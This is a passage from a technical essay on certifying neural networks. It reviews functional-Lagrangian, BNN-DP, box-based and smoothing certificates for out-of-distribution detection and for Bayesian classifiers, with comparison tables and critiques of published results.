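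The table compares results from the February 2021 version of the paper with those from a rerun in the appendix of the November version. The rerun used cruder activation bounds for the random layers, computed with interval arithmetic. The baseline is bound propagation alone, and the adversarial AUCs come from the rerun.

| Network | Radius | Baseline, February | New method, February | Baseline, rerun | New method, rerun | Adversarial AUC |
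|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.01 | 59% | 68% | 55.4% | 67.5% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian | 0.03 | 46% | 54% | 38.7% | 54.5% | 88.6% |
| Bayesian | 0.05 | 28% | 37% | 19.1% | 36.0% | 88.8% |
| LeNet, dropout | 0.01 | 44% | 28% | 0.0% | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| LeNet, dropout | 0.03 | 1.6% | 12% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 57.6% |
| LeNet, dropout | 0.05 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 44.0% |

On the Bayesian network, the functional Lagrangian raised the guaranteed AUC by 8 to 17 points, and the guaranteed AUC was above 50% at the two smaller radii. On LeNet, it was always below 30%.

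The Bayesian network's adversarial AUC rises with the radius, from 86.9% at 0.01 to 88.8% at 0.05. The true worst-case AUC cannot rise, because every perturbation allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one, so the attack at the larger radii must have missed perturbations that it found at the smallest. Reusing those would bring the figure at 0.05 down to 86.9% or less, and a stronger attack might lower it much further. Part of the wide gap between 36% and 89% may therefore come from a weak attack rather than a loose proof.

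The most prominent result concerns the three CIFAR classifiers with dropout from the previous section. Berrada and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 and used 500 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, as unfamiliar inputs. They named the networks VGG-16, VGG-32 and VGG-64 after the number of filters in the first layer, although the number in a VGG name usually refers to layers.

At a radius of 0.001, the baseline's guaranteed AUC was 0% on all three. The functional Lagrangian guaranteed 25.6% to 29.5%, compared with adversarial AUCs of 61% to 67%. With the cruder activation bounds, it still guaranteed 21.7%, 23.8% and 28.6%.

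These figures show that the method can prove something where the baseline proves nothing, but they are below the 50% that a random score would get, and the radius is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an 8-bit image stores them in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a radius of 0.001 around such an image contains no other 8-bit image. The certificate covers attackers who can feed unrounded numbers into the network, and small numerical differences from preprocessing, but not even the smallest visible edit to a stored photograph.

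### An unexplained change in the baseline

In the February version's table, the baseline beat the new method in only one case, LeNet at radius 0.01, by 44% to 28%, and the paper notes this. In the November version, the baseline's figure is 0, so it no longer beats the new method. Berrada and colleagues do not explain the change. The public record lists two versions, and the comment on the second describes it only as the camera-ready copy for NeurIPS.

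In the rest of the table, the new method's results and the adversarial AUCs agree between the two versions to within about one point, so the networks and images were probably the same. But the baseline's results fell in five rows and stayed at 0 in the sixth. This suggests that the baseline itself changed, perhaps in the last step, which turns activation bounds into a limit on the confidence.

This step is also suspect for a theoretical reason. If all multipliers are zero, the dual bound is the highest softmax value that the limits on the logits allow. A search that kept its best bound could therefore never do worse than a baseline that used only those limits. The 16-point loss in February means either that the baseline had tighter information or that the search ended with multipliers that gave a worse bound than zero multipliers would. The baseline may have also used limits on the differences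 between logits, as the baseline for deterministic networks did. This would fit the pattern, but no source confirms it.

Both methods give a valid limit for every image, so a user can run both and use the smaller limit.

### Results for deterministic networks

The February version also tested three networks without randomness, each with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. They were trained with CEDA, a method that penalises high confidence on a large collection of unrelated images but ignores perturbations. The networks were therefore verification-agnostic, though they had been trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images. (One sentence of the paper names a related method, ACET, which does use perturbed images, but the description of the set-up and the appendix both name CEDA.) SVHN, one of the datasets, consists of photographed house numbers. The evaluation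 used the first 1,000 test images of each unfamiliar dataset.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Radius | Baseline | New method | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 0.01 | 65% | 79% | 91% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 0.03 | 10% | 15% | 86% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 65% | 86% | 95% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1% | 8% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1/255 | 30% | 40% | 75% |

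These certificates are stronger than those for dropout networks, and at radius 0.01 they are fairly close to the attack results. They become much weaker when the radius triples. For the SVHN network, the guaranteed AUC drops from 86% to 8% while the adversarial AUC drops only from 95% to 81%, so at radius 0.03 the guarantee gives almost no information about the true value.

### Training networks to be certifiable

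A different approach is to train a network so that even a crude verifier gives good limits. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this a year earlier with a method called GOOD. They use interval arithmetic to compute an upper limit $d_{kl}$ on the difference between the logits of labels $k$ and $l$ over all permitted perturbations. The confidence then satisfies

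$$h(z') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l \exp(-d_{kl})}$$

With ten labels and every difference limited to 0.5, the confidence is at most 0.155. If the limit is 5, it can reach 0.94. During training, GOOD penalizes the largest $d_{kl}$ on unrelated images, in addition to the usual penalty for misclassifying familiar ones.

An experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues is almost directly comparable with one by Berrada and colleagues. Both groups trained on SVHN, used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar dataset and allowed perturbations of 0.03. Berrada and colleagues used the functional Lagrangian to certify an AUC of 8% for their CEDA network. Bitterwolf and colleagues certified 98.1% for a GOOD network. That network classified 96.3% of the house numbers correctly, compared with 95.5% for their normally trained network. The architectures differ, but that can hardly account for a gap of 90 points. Meinke and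 colleagues also call the guarantees from certified training "significantly better".

The comparison reflects differences between the networks more than between the verifiers. GOOD gets the better result with the weaker verification method because its network was trained to suit that method. A stronger verifier could improve the guarantee only slightly, since the same network's adversarial AUC is 98.4%, 0.3 points above its guaranteed AUC.

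Certified training also had failures. The table shows three results for GOOD100, which applies the worst-case penalty to all the unrelated images, and for GOOD80, which applies it only to the 80% that are easiest to certify. The difference matters on CIFAR-10 because the unrelated images, a scraped collection of 80 million, include some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Training a network to be unsure about those also makes it less sure about familiar images.

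| Network | Unfamiliar images | Radius | AUC without attack | Guaranteed AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD80, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% | 90.1% |
| GOOD100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 70.0% | 54.2% | 90.1% |
| GOOD100, MNIST | EMNIST letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% | 98.7% |

A normally trained CIFAR-10 network reached an AUC of 84.3% without attack, so GOOD100's guarantee came with a loss of 14 points in ordinary performance. Both CIFAR-10 results are still higher than those of the dropout networks, and they hold at a radius ten times as large. In the MNIST experiment, the radius was 0.3, large enough to turn a black pixel dark grey, and almost nothing could be guaranteed.

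Training was also fragile. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD on CIFAR-100 as the training dataset, no network classified more than 25% of the images correctly. Their own method, ProoD, avoids the problem by never certifying the classifier. A second, small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the input is familiar, and the system mixes the classifier's answer with a uniform guess over the $K$ labels:

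$$\hat{p}(y|x) = p(y|x)\, q(x) + \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - q(x)\right)$$

Since $p(y|x)$ is at most 1, the confidence is at most $\frac{K-1}{K} q(x) + \frac{1}{K}$. If interval arithmetic proves that $q$ stays below 0.2 around an OOD image, a ten-label system is at most 28% confident there. This bound holds for any classifier, so only the discriminator needs certified training.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD kept 94.99% accuracy, compared with 95.01% for a normal network. Its guaranteed AUC at radius 0.01 was 53.3% against SVHN and at least 45% against CIFAR-100. On larger photographs, from a nine-class subset of ImageNet, it had a guaranteed AUC of 57.5% against pictures of flowers and an accuracy of 97.25%.

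The case for the functional Lagrangian is that it works on a finished network, whereas certified training needs control over the training process and a suitable collection of unrelated images. ProoD weakens this argument because one can attach its discriminator to an existing classifier, although Meinke and colleagues got stronger guarantees when they trained the classifier with the discriminator in place. ProoD's bound would also carry over to Bayesian and dropout networks without any reasoning about the random weights, since an expected softmax value is at most 1. Unlike ProoD, the functional Lagrangian offers a guarantee about the network's own confidence, which matters to someone who wants to know whether a Bayesian network's uncertainty is trustworthy.

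All of these results are limited by their use of the AUC, which averages over thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one. Meinke and colleagues also computed the share of perturbed OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. They report that no method they tested, including their own, gave a non-trivial guarantee on this number.

### Certificates from added noise

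Interval bounds grow with depth, so they are too loose to use on large networks that have had no special training. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth et al., 2023) instead applies randomized smoothing to OOD inputs. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and averages the classifier's softmax values over the noise. For any classifier, the slope of this average is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, so a perturbation with Euclidean length $r$ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) raises the averaged confidence by at most $0.80\, r/\sigma$.

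This lets us calculate what smoothing would guarantee at the radius of the CIFAR dropout experiment. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by at most 0.001 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.055. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed confidence can then rise by no more than 0.18, whatever the size of the network. An OOD image with a smoothed confidence of 0.3 would be certified to stay below 0.48.

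Franco and colleagues state a narrower theorem, which assumes that the smoothed confidence exceeds one half. This excludes the OOD images on which the network is rightly unsure. Their proof bounds the slope without that assumption, so the limit also holds for those images.

Smoothing has two drawbacks. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and noise can hurt accuracy. Franco and colleagues clean the image before classification with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The average over the noise also has no exact formula, so in practice they estimate it from many samples, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. The functional Lagrangian with linear multipliers has neither drawback, because it computes the averages it needs exactly.

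*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies smoothing to factory inspection, where the unfamiliar inputs are defective products. It reports a certified AUC of 98.2% for images of grids under perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.2. The paper concludes that no such perturbation can reduce the AUC below that, but if the averages used in smoothing are estimated from samples, this guarantee too holds only with high probability.

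### Which images, and which predictions?

A guaranteed AUC from the functional Lagrangian covers only the OOD images used to compute it. The 500 letters are a sample, so one can expect similar results for other letters from EMNIST, with the usual statistical error. There is no such basis for extending the result to Greek letters, photographs or a blank page. The confidences on the familiar images are also averages over random weights or masks, and with 128 dropout neurons nobody can compute these exactly. The comparison therefore involves some sampling error, even though the limits for the OOD images do not.

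The limits themselves apply to the expected softmax, whereas a deployed network averages a finite number $n$ of passes. The average can stray in either direction, but only an excess over the certified limit matters here, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its probability. If $\mu$ is a label's true average and $\bar{s}_n$ the average over $n$ passes, then

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\bar{s}_n \ge \mu + t\right) \le \exp(-2nt^2)$$

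For $n$ = 1,000 and $t$ = 0.05, the right-hand side is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. If a verifier has certified that a label's expected confidence never exceeds 0.30, the system will report 0.35 or more for that label at most 0.7% of the time. If all ten labels have this certified limit, the chance that at least one reaches 0.35 is at most 6.7%. Raising $n$ to 1,461 passes lowers that bound to 0.7%.

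An attacker can exploit the remaining probability by submitting the same image repeatedly. If the system draws new masks for every query, 100 submissions raise the upper bound on the chance of at least one such failure from 0.7% to 49%. The true chance may be much smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality is often loose.

Some systems save time by drawing their weights or masks once and reusing them for every input. The inequality then gives no guarantee against an attacker, because it holds only if the image does not depend on the draws. Someone who knows the 1,000 stored masks can search for a perturbation that works against those particular masks. Such a system is a deterministic network made of 1,000 smaller ones, so a guarantee against this attacker would have to cover that network directly.

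## How well does it certify Bayesian classifiers, and have later methods done better?

If a system draws one set of weights and keeps it, the user wants to know how likely the drawn network is to be right on every permitted input. If the system instead averages over many draws, the average prediction has to be right on each permitted input. Berrada and colleagues certified average predictions, using Bayesian networks that a group at Oxford had trained to study the single-draw guarantee.

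### One sampled network or the average of all

Let $T$ be a set of inputs, for example all small changes to one image, and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights $w$ gives an acceptable output on all of $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) = \mathbb{P}_w\left(f^w(x) \in S \text{ for every } x \in T\right)$$

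In a 2023 follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues call this probabilistic robustness. They contrast it with decision robustness, which requires the final decision, based on the averaged softmax, to be acceptable for every $x$ in $T$. Berrada and colleagues' robust classification specification is a case of decision robustness.

$P_{\text{safe}}$ can be 0 even when the Bayesian classifier is right on every input in $T$. Suppose the posterior (the distribution of the weights after training) consists of three equally likely networks, and $T$ contains three inputs. Network 1 is wrong only on input 1, network 2 only on input 2 and network 3 only on input 3. No network is right on all three inputs, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. But two of the three networks are right on each input. If a network gives the right label a probability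 of 0.9 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, the average is 0.67 on every input, so the Bayesian classifier is right on all three.

In general, as Wicker and colleagues showed in 2020,

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) \le \min_{x \in T} \mathbb{P}_w\left(f^w(x) \in S\right)$$

because a network that is right everywhere is also right at the worst input. Berrada and colleagues cite this inequality as a reason to prefer their own, less restrictive property. The right-hand side still differs from what they certify, however, since a majority of networks can be right while the average is wrong. If the right networks in the example gave the right label only 0.6, and the wrong one gave it 0.05, the average would be 0.42 and the classifier would pick the wrong label.

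High probabilistic robustness implies decision robustness if the networks are confident enough. If 90% of the sampled networks give the right label a probability above 0.8 on all of $T$, the average probability is above 0.72 everywhere on $T$, whatever the other 10% do. This argument relies on softmax values being nonnegative, so it fails for logits.

### Adding up the probability of safe weights

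Wicker and colleagues bound $P_{\text{safe}}$ from below by searching for regions of weights that are provably safe. They draw a weight vector from the posterior and put a box around it. Then they propagate the box of weights and the set of inputs through the network together, using either intervals or linear functions as bounds. If every output in the resulting range is acceptable, every network with weights in the box is safe. The sum of the probabilities of non-overlapping safe boxes is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The method needs no truncation because it counts any weights outside the boxes as unsafe.

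For independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight, so it shrinks quickly as networks grow. The MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons has 118,282 weights and biases. A box around the mean has to extend about 4.5 standard deviations in every direction to contain half the probability. The method can therefore give a useful bound for such a network only if the standard deviations are small enough for a box this wide to pass the safety check.

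*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) introduced two improved methods, PIE and GIE. Both matched or beat the sampling approach on all networks tested, sometimes by a wide margin, especially on networks with one hidden layer. For most networks, a gap remained between the certified probability and an empirical estimate. That estimate came from checking 50 sampled networks with interval bounds, so it moves in steps of two percentage points. Interval bounds also miss some robust networks, so the true gap may be larger.

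### Robust accuracy on MNIST

Berrada and colleagues cut off each Gaussian weight in the Oxford networks at three standard deviations and used linear multipliers. For each of the first 500 test images, they tried to prove that the averaged prediction stays correct under every perturbation up to a radius $\epsilon$, and they counted the successes. The table gives the results with two kinds of activation bounds, plain intervals and the linear bounds that Wicker and colleagues had extended to random weights. For the networks with two hidden layers, the number of neurons appears to be the total for both layers.

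| Hidden layers | Neurons | Radius | Baseline, linear bounds | New method, linear bounds | Baseline, intervals | New method, intervals | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 43.8% | 65.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 64.6% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 35.0% | 57.0% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 29.4% | 36.9% | 79.4% |
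| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 46.0% | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% | 74.8% |

With linear bounds, the functional Lagrangian certified 10 to 14 percentage points more images than the baseline on the networks with one hidden layer, closing a little under two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the accuracy under attack. With 512 neurons, the certified share rose from 60.2% to 74.6%, the result given in the paper's abstract. On the largest network with two hidden layers, it rose three points, from 39.4% to 42.4%, which was still 32 points below the accuracy under attack.

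The activation bounds mattered more than the multipliers. In all six rows, the baseline with linear bounds certified more images than the functional Lagrangian with intervals, and it took about 17 seconds per image instead of six to seven minutes. Adding the multiplier search to the linear bounds took almost nine minutes per image, so certifying 500 images on one network would take about three days on a single GPU.

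When the baseline certifies an image, it proves more than the specification requires. Its limits on the logits hold for every weight vector inside the cut-offs, so each of those networks, on its own, gives the right label for every permitted input. The baseline certifies 60% of the images, which suggests that the weights vary little and the Bayesian networks are close to deterministic. Later comparisons confirmed that Bayesian networks with more uncertainty are harder to certify.

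The networks with two hidden layers were tested at a radius of 0.001, which barely changes the input, so most of the difficulty probably comes from the random weights. The verifier has to prove a bound on the average prediction, which sampling could estimate well at a single image within seconds. Linear multipliers can use only the mean weights and the worst-case range of each activation to prove that bound. Accuracy under attack is 75% to 89%, so these networks probably also misclassify many unaltered digits, which ordinary networks rarely do.

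### What truncation at three standard deviations leaves out

In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) criticised the functional Lagrangian because its bounds cover only weights within three standard deviations of their means. A Gaussian weight lies in that range with probability 0.9973, so $N$ independent weights all do with probability $0.9973^N$. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, they wrote, the method verifies only 0.1% of the posterior. With one input and one output, such a network has 2,497 weights and biases, and $0.9973^{2497}$ is indeed about 0.12%. For the MNIST network with 118,282 weights and biases, the probability is about $10^{-139}$, and a typical draw has about 320 weights outside the cut-offs. Adams and colleagues conclude that the bounds are optimistic and are not guaranteed to hold for the original network.

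As a statement about the published certificates, this is correct. Let $d$ be the wrong label's softmax value minus the right label's, and let $P$ be the probability that all weights lie inside the cut-offs. Since $d$ is at most 1, all one can conclude about the full network is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{full}}[d] \le P \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{truncated}}[d] + (1 - P)$$

With $P$ = 0.001 the right-hand side is positive whatever the certificate proves, so the certificate does not transfer. The guarantee is still valid for the truncated network. Berrada and colleagues state the assumption with their theorem and repeat it among the limitations.

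The figure of $10^{-139}$ nevertheless exaggerates the practical problem, because the proof requires the activations to stay inside their boxes, and they can do so even if many weights lie outside the cut-offs. In the earlier example of a random layer with 128 inputs, truncation limits each output to between −38.4 and 38.4. With the full Gaussian weights, at least one of the 128 weights lies outside its cut-off in 29% of draws. But an output would have to deviate by at least 34 standard deviations to exceed the limit, and the chance of that is below $10^{-250}$.

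Truncation also leaves the mean weights unchanged, so a small correction for activations that fall outside their bounds would probably extend many of the certificates to the full Gaussian network. The correction would be larger for a neuron that depends mostly on one weight, since its bounds may be only about three standard deviations from its mean. Berrada and colleagues did not compute this correction.

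A simpler option is to deploy the truncated network, in which the system redraws any weight that falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. This reduces the variance of each weight by 2.7% and makes the certificate apply to the network that is running. Adams and colleagues cite earlier work by Lechner and others that truncates the posterior to make a network safe by construction.

### BNN-DP

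Adams and colleagues wanted a method that covers the whole posterior. Like Berrada and colleagues, they bound the network's average output for every input in a set. Their method, BNN-DP, uses the value functions $V_k$, which are also optimal functional multipliers, and $V_0(x)$ is the network's average output for the input $x$. BNN-DP bounds each value function above and below with piecewise-linear functions.

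The algorithm first goes forward through the network and, at each layer, finds a box that contains nearly all of the probability. It treats everything outside the box as a second region. Splitting the box further can give tighter bounds, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments.

It then works backwards from the classifier's output, where it finds the highest and lowest softmax values in each region and weights them by the region's probability. If a label's softmax value is at most 0.3 in the box, and the box has a probability of 0.99, its average softmax value is at most 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307. The region outside the box is unbounded, but it adds little because its probability is small.

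To pass a linear bound back through a hidden layer, the algorithm needs only the average output of each neuron. The input $\zeta$ of a neuron is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that depend on the previous layer's activations. For a ReLU, the average has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(\zeta)] = \mu\, \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\, \varphi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

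This is a convex function of the previous layer's activations, so a tangent plane lies below it everywhere, and a second plane through its highest points on the edge of the region lies above it. With several regions, the algorithm applies similar formulas to each one. In the unbounded regions it uses the fact that Gaussian tails shrink faster than a linear function grows. Once it reaches the input, it only needs the maximum and minimum of linear functions over the permitted inputs, which are easy to find.

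A single neuron illustrates the gain over linear multipliers. Suppose its input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the true average of its ReLU output is 0.40. The table gives upper bounds on that average. The truncated average is almost the same as the full one.

| Method | Cut-off at 3 standard deviations | Cut-off at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation bounds only | 3 | 5 |
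| Functional Lagrangian, linear multiplier | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Functional Lagrangian, quadratic multiplier | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| BNN-DP, for a single input (no cut-off) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The linear multiplier's bound loosens as the cut-off widens, while the quadratic multiplier's bound hardly changes. With linear multipliers, the slack of about 1.1 per neuron adds up across the hundreds of neurons in a wide layer.

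BNN-DP also fits within the functional Lagrangian framework if we use its upper bounds $\hat{V}_k$ as the functional multipliers. By construction, $\hat{V}_K$ is at least the quantity that the specification averages, and each $\hat{V}_k$ is at least the average of $\hat{V}_{k+1}$ over the next layer. The inner problems for the output and middle layers therefore have maxima of at most zero, and the input problem gives at most the BNN-DP bound. So every upper bound from BNN-DP is also a valid functional Lagrangian bound with piecewise linear multipliers. It needs no activation boxes, since the inequalities hold for all activations. Berrada and colleagues had hoped that new choices of multipliers would lead to better algorithms, and BNN-DP can be read as such an algorithm, although Adams and colleagues present it as an alternative to the framework.

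### BNN-DP against the functional Lagrangian

Adams and colleagues compared the two methods on regression networks and classifiers. They ran the functional Lagrangian with cut-offs at three and five standard deviations. For the regression networks, they measured the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the average output, where smaller is better. The table shows results for Kin8nm, a dataset on the movement of an eight-link robot arm, averaged over 100 test points.

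| Network | Radius | BNN-DP | Functional Lagrangian, 5 standard deviations | Functional Lagrangian, 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 hidden layers of 128 | 0.001 | 0.240 | 1,460 | 421 |
| 3 hidden layers of 128 | 0.0005 | 0.964 | 433,149 | 232,812 |
| 3 hidden layers of 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 3,441,471 | 21,877,545 |

Adams and colleagues describe the improvement as one to four orders of magnitude, though the ratios in their results range from about 7 to 450,000. The two methods took similar amounts of time. They explain the improvement by saying that the functional Lagrangian considers the worst combination of weights at each layer. This is true of the activation bounds, on which linear multipliers depend, but not of the framework in general, which averages over each layer's weights.

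Part of the difference is due to an incomplete search. In the last row, the bound with the narrower cut-off is about six times as large as the bound with the wider one. This could not happen if both searches had found the best multipliers, because the multipliers from the wider cut-off are also valid for the narrower one, where no inner maximum is larger. A better search would have reduced the bound from 21.9 million to at most 3.4 million, which is still too large to be useful.

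BNN-DP also reaches a limit in the last row. In a similar test with a noisy sine curve of two variables, its upper and lower bounds for a network with three layers of 256 neurons were 14 apart on average. The curve presumably stays within a range of about 2, so bounds this wide don't usefully constrain the prediction.

For classifiers, the measure was the largest radius at which a method could prove that the decision does not change, again averaged over 100 test points, so here larger is better. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

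| Dataset | Network | BNN-DP | Functional Lagrangian, 5 standard deviations | Functional Lagrangian, 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 hidden layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0102 |
| MNIST | 1 hidden layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| MNIST | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 hidden layer of 64 | 0.0128 | 0.0077 | 0.0080 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 convolutional layer, 1 hidden layer of 64 | 0.00065 | 0.00112 | 0.00122 |
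| CIFAR-10 | 3 convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 0.00021 |

On every fully connected classifier, BNN-DP certified radii 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as those from the functional Lagrangian. It took about 20 seconds on average, compared with roughly 13 minutes. The fairest comparison uses the cut-off at five standard deviations, where the truncated posterior is close to the full one. The MNIST network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons has 50,890 weights and biases, and all of them lie within five standard deviations in 97% of draws. A certificate for the truncated network would therefore carry over to the full one with a correction of about 0.03.

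The order was reversed on convolutional networks, where the functional Lagrangian certified radii 1.3 to 1.9 times as large. Adams and colleagues call these slightly larger, and the method took minutes instead of seconds. They attribute its advantage to truncation, which discards a larger share of the posterior as networks grow. This explanation is doubtful, because these networks have Gaussian weights only in the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers use dropout, which is already bounded, so truncation changes nothing there. Without padding, the Fashion-MNIST network in the table has about 80,700 Gaussian weights, and a cut at five standard deviations leaves out less than 5% of their joint probability. The functional Lagrangian still did better with that cut-off.

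A better explanation may be how the two methods handle the softmax. BNN-DP replaces it with one constant per region, while the functional Lagrangian searches for the exact maximum over all logits. Adams and colleagues attribute BNN-DP's speed on classifiers to this simplification. All the radii for convolutional networks are below 0.0013, less than a third of one step in an 8-bit image, so neither method proves anything about visible changes.

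### Bounds from boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues took another route in 2023. They extended their boxes of weights from probabilistic to decision robustness, and added upper bounds to the lower ones. For non-overlapping boxes $J_1, \dots, J_n$ with probabilities $P(J_i)$, the average softmax value of a label $c$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\text{softmax}(f^w(x))_c\right] \le \sum_i P(J_i) \max_{x \in T,\; w \in J_i} \text{softmax}(f^w(x))_c + \left(1 - \sum_i P(J_i)\right)$$

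for every $x$ in $T$. The last term assumes the worst about all weights outside the boxes, so the bound covers the full posterior. This was one of the advantages that Wicker and colleagues claimed over the functional Lagrangian, which needs a clipped posterior.

The method works especially well if the posterior is a finite list of sampled networks, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to train Bayesian neural networks. Each box is then a single point with a known probability, and the verifier bounds each network separately and averages the results. The same calculation would cover a system that stores its draws and reuses them for every input. A certificate for the expected softmax gives no guarantee for such a system. The averaged bound can still be loose, because it allows the attacker to choose a different worst input for each network.

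For Gaussian weights, the reported results are hard to reconcile with the formula. Wicker and colleagues tested an aircraft collision avoidance system of 40 small networks, each of which recommends one of five turns. They divided all possible encounters into 1.8 million cells and report that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is provably above 0.98 in 74.0% of the cells and below 0.05 in 20.6%. According to the paper, they used five boxes per cell, each extending 2.5 standard deviations in every direction. Every network has 125 hidden neurons, so it has 625 weights between the hidden layer and the five outputs. The probability that all 625 lie inside such a box is at most $0.9876^{625}$, or 0.04%. Five boxes therefore contain at most 0.2% of the posterior, far too little to prove that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds 0.98.

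The discrepancy is larger on MNIST, where the network has 128 hidden neurons and more than 100,000 weights. With that many weights, five boxes of this size hold less than $10^{-550}$ of the probability, so the lower and upper bounds on every softmax value should be almost exactly 0 and 1. But the reported lower bound on the right label's probability, averaged over 1,000 images, stays above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.075. Either the real settings differed from the printed ones, or the bounds do not cover the full posterior. Until someone resolves this, these bounds are not evidence that the method beats the functional Lagrangian. The results for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo do not have this problem.

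The paper's traffic sign experiment also shows how much certification depends on training. A Bayesian convolutional network with 471,000 parameters was trained to distinguish two kinds of German road sign. With ordinary training it reached 98% accuracy, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any images. With robust training, they certified 53.8% of 250 images at a radius of 2/255, but accuracy fell to 72% (guessing would give about 50%). Here too, the boxes of three standard deviations are much too small for the formula.

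### Estimates of the worst draws

*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, because an average over all outcomes can hide a dangerous minority. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and $\alpha = 0.25$ gives the average over the worst quarter.

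Their method, RAC-BNN, samples both perturbed inputs and weights, runs the network on each pair and computes the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst results. A statistical inequality bounds the error of this estimate at a chosen confidence level. On Fashion-MNIST, they measured the highest probability of any wrong label minus that of the right one, so a negative number means a correct answer. Under pixel noise, this difference averaged −0.19 over all outcomes but 0.89 over the worst quarter, each with a margin of error of 0.1, so the classifier was right on average but confidently wrong in a substantial minority of cases.

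Zhang and colleagues also report that RAC-BNN is tighter than BNN-DP. On MNIST, RAC-BNN's bounds were 0.1 apart and took 4 seconds, while BNN-DP's were 1.57 apart and took 25 seconds. But these numbers measure different things. RAC-BNN's result describes inputs drawn at random from a distribution, whereas BNN-DP and the functional Lagrangian cover the worst input in a set. The user of RAC-BNN also chooses the width in advance and draws as many samples as that width requires.

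RAC-BNN suits random disturbances with a known distribution, but it gives no guarantee against an adversary. On MNIST, it needs 2,520 random samples for an error of at most 0.1 in the overall average, at 95% confidence. If one perturbation in a million fools the classifier, that many samples miss it with a probability of 99.7%, while an attacker may well find it. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many samples, and so does halving $\alpha$, the share of worst outcomes being averaged. For the worst quarter of outcomes, an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the method needs 236,783 samples.

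## What can be certified when the input noise is only partly known?

Berrada and colleagues tested the distributionally robust specification on a deterministic network. In this specification, the input noise may follow any distribution from a family.

### Noise of limited size

Write the input as $\mu + \omega$, where $\mu$ is the image and $\omega$ contains one noise value per pixel. The family contains every distribution that meets four conditions:

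- The noise on each pixel has mean zero.
- The noise values of different pixels are independent.
- Each noise value lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
- The noise has sub-Gaussian tails with parameter $\sigma$, which means that for every real number $t$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\omega_i}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The left side grows quickly with $t$ if large errors are common. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives equality for every $t$, so the condition roughly means that large errors are no more common than under that Gaussian. Berrada and colleagues also assume that all pixels have the same noise distribution, but their proof does not need this assumption.

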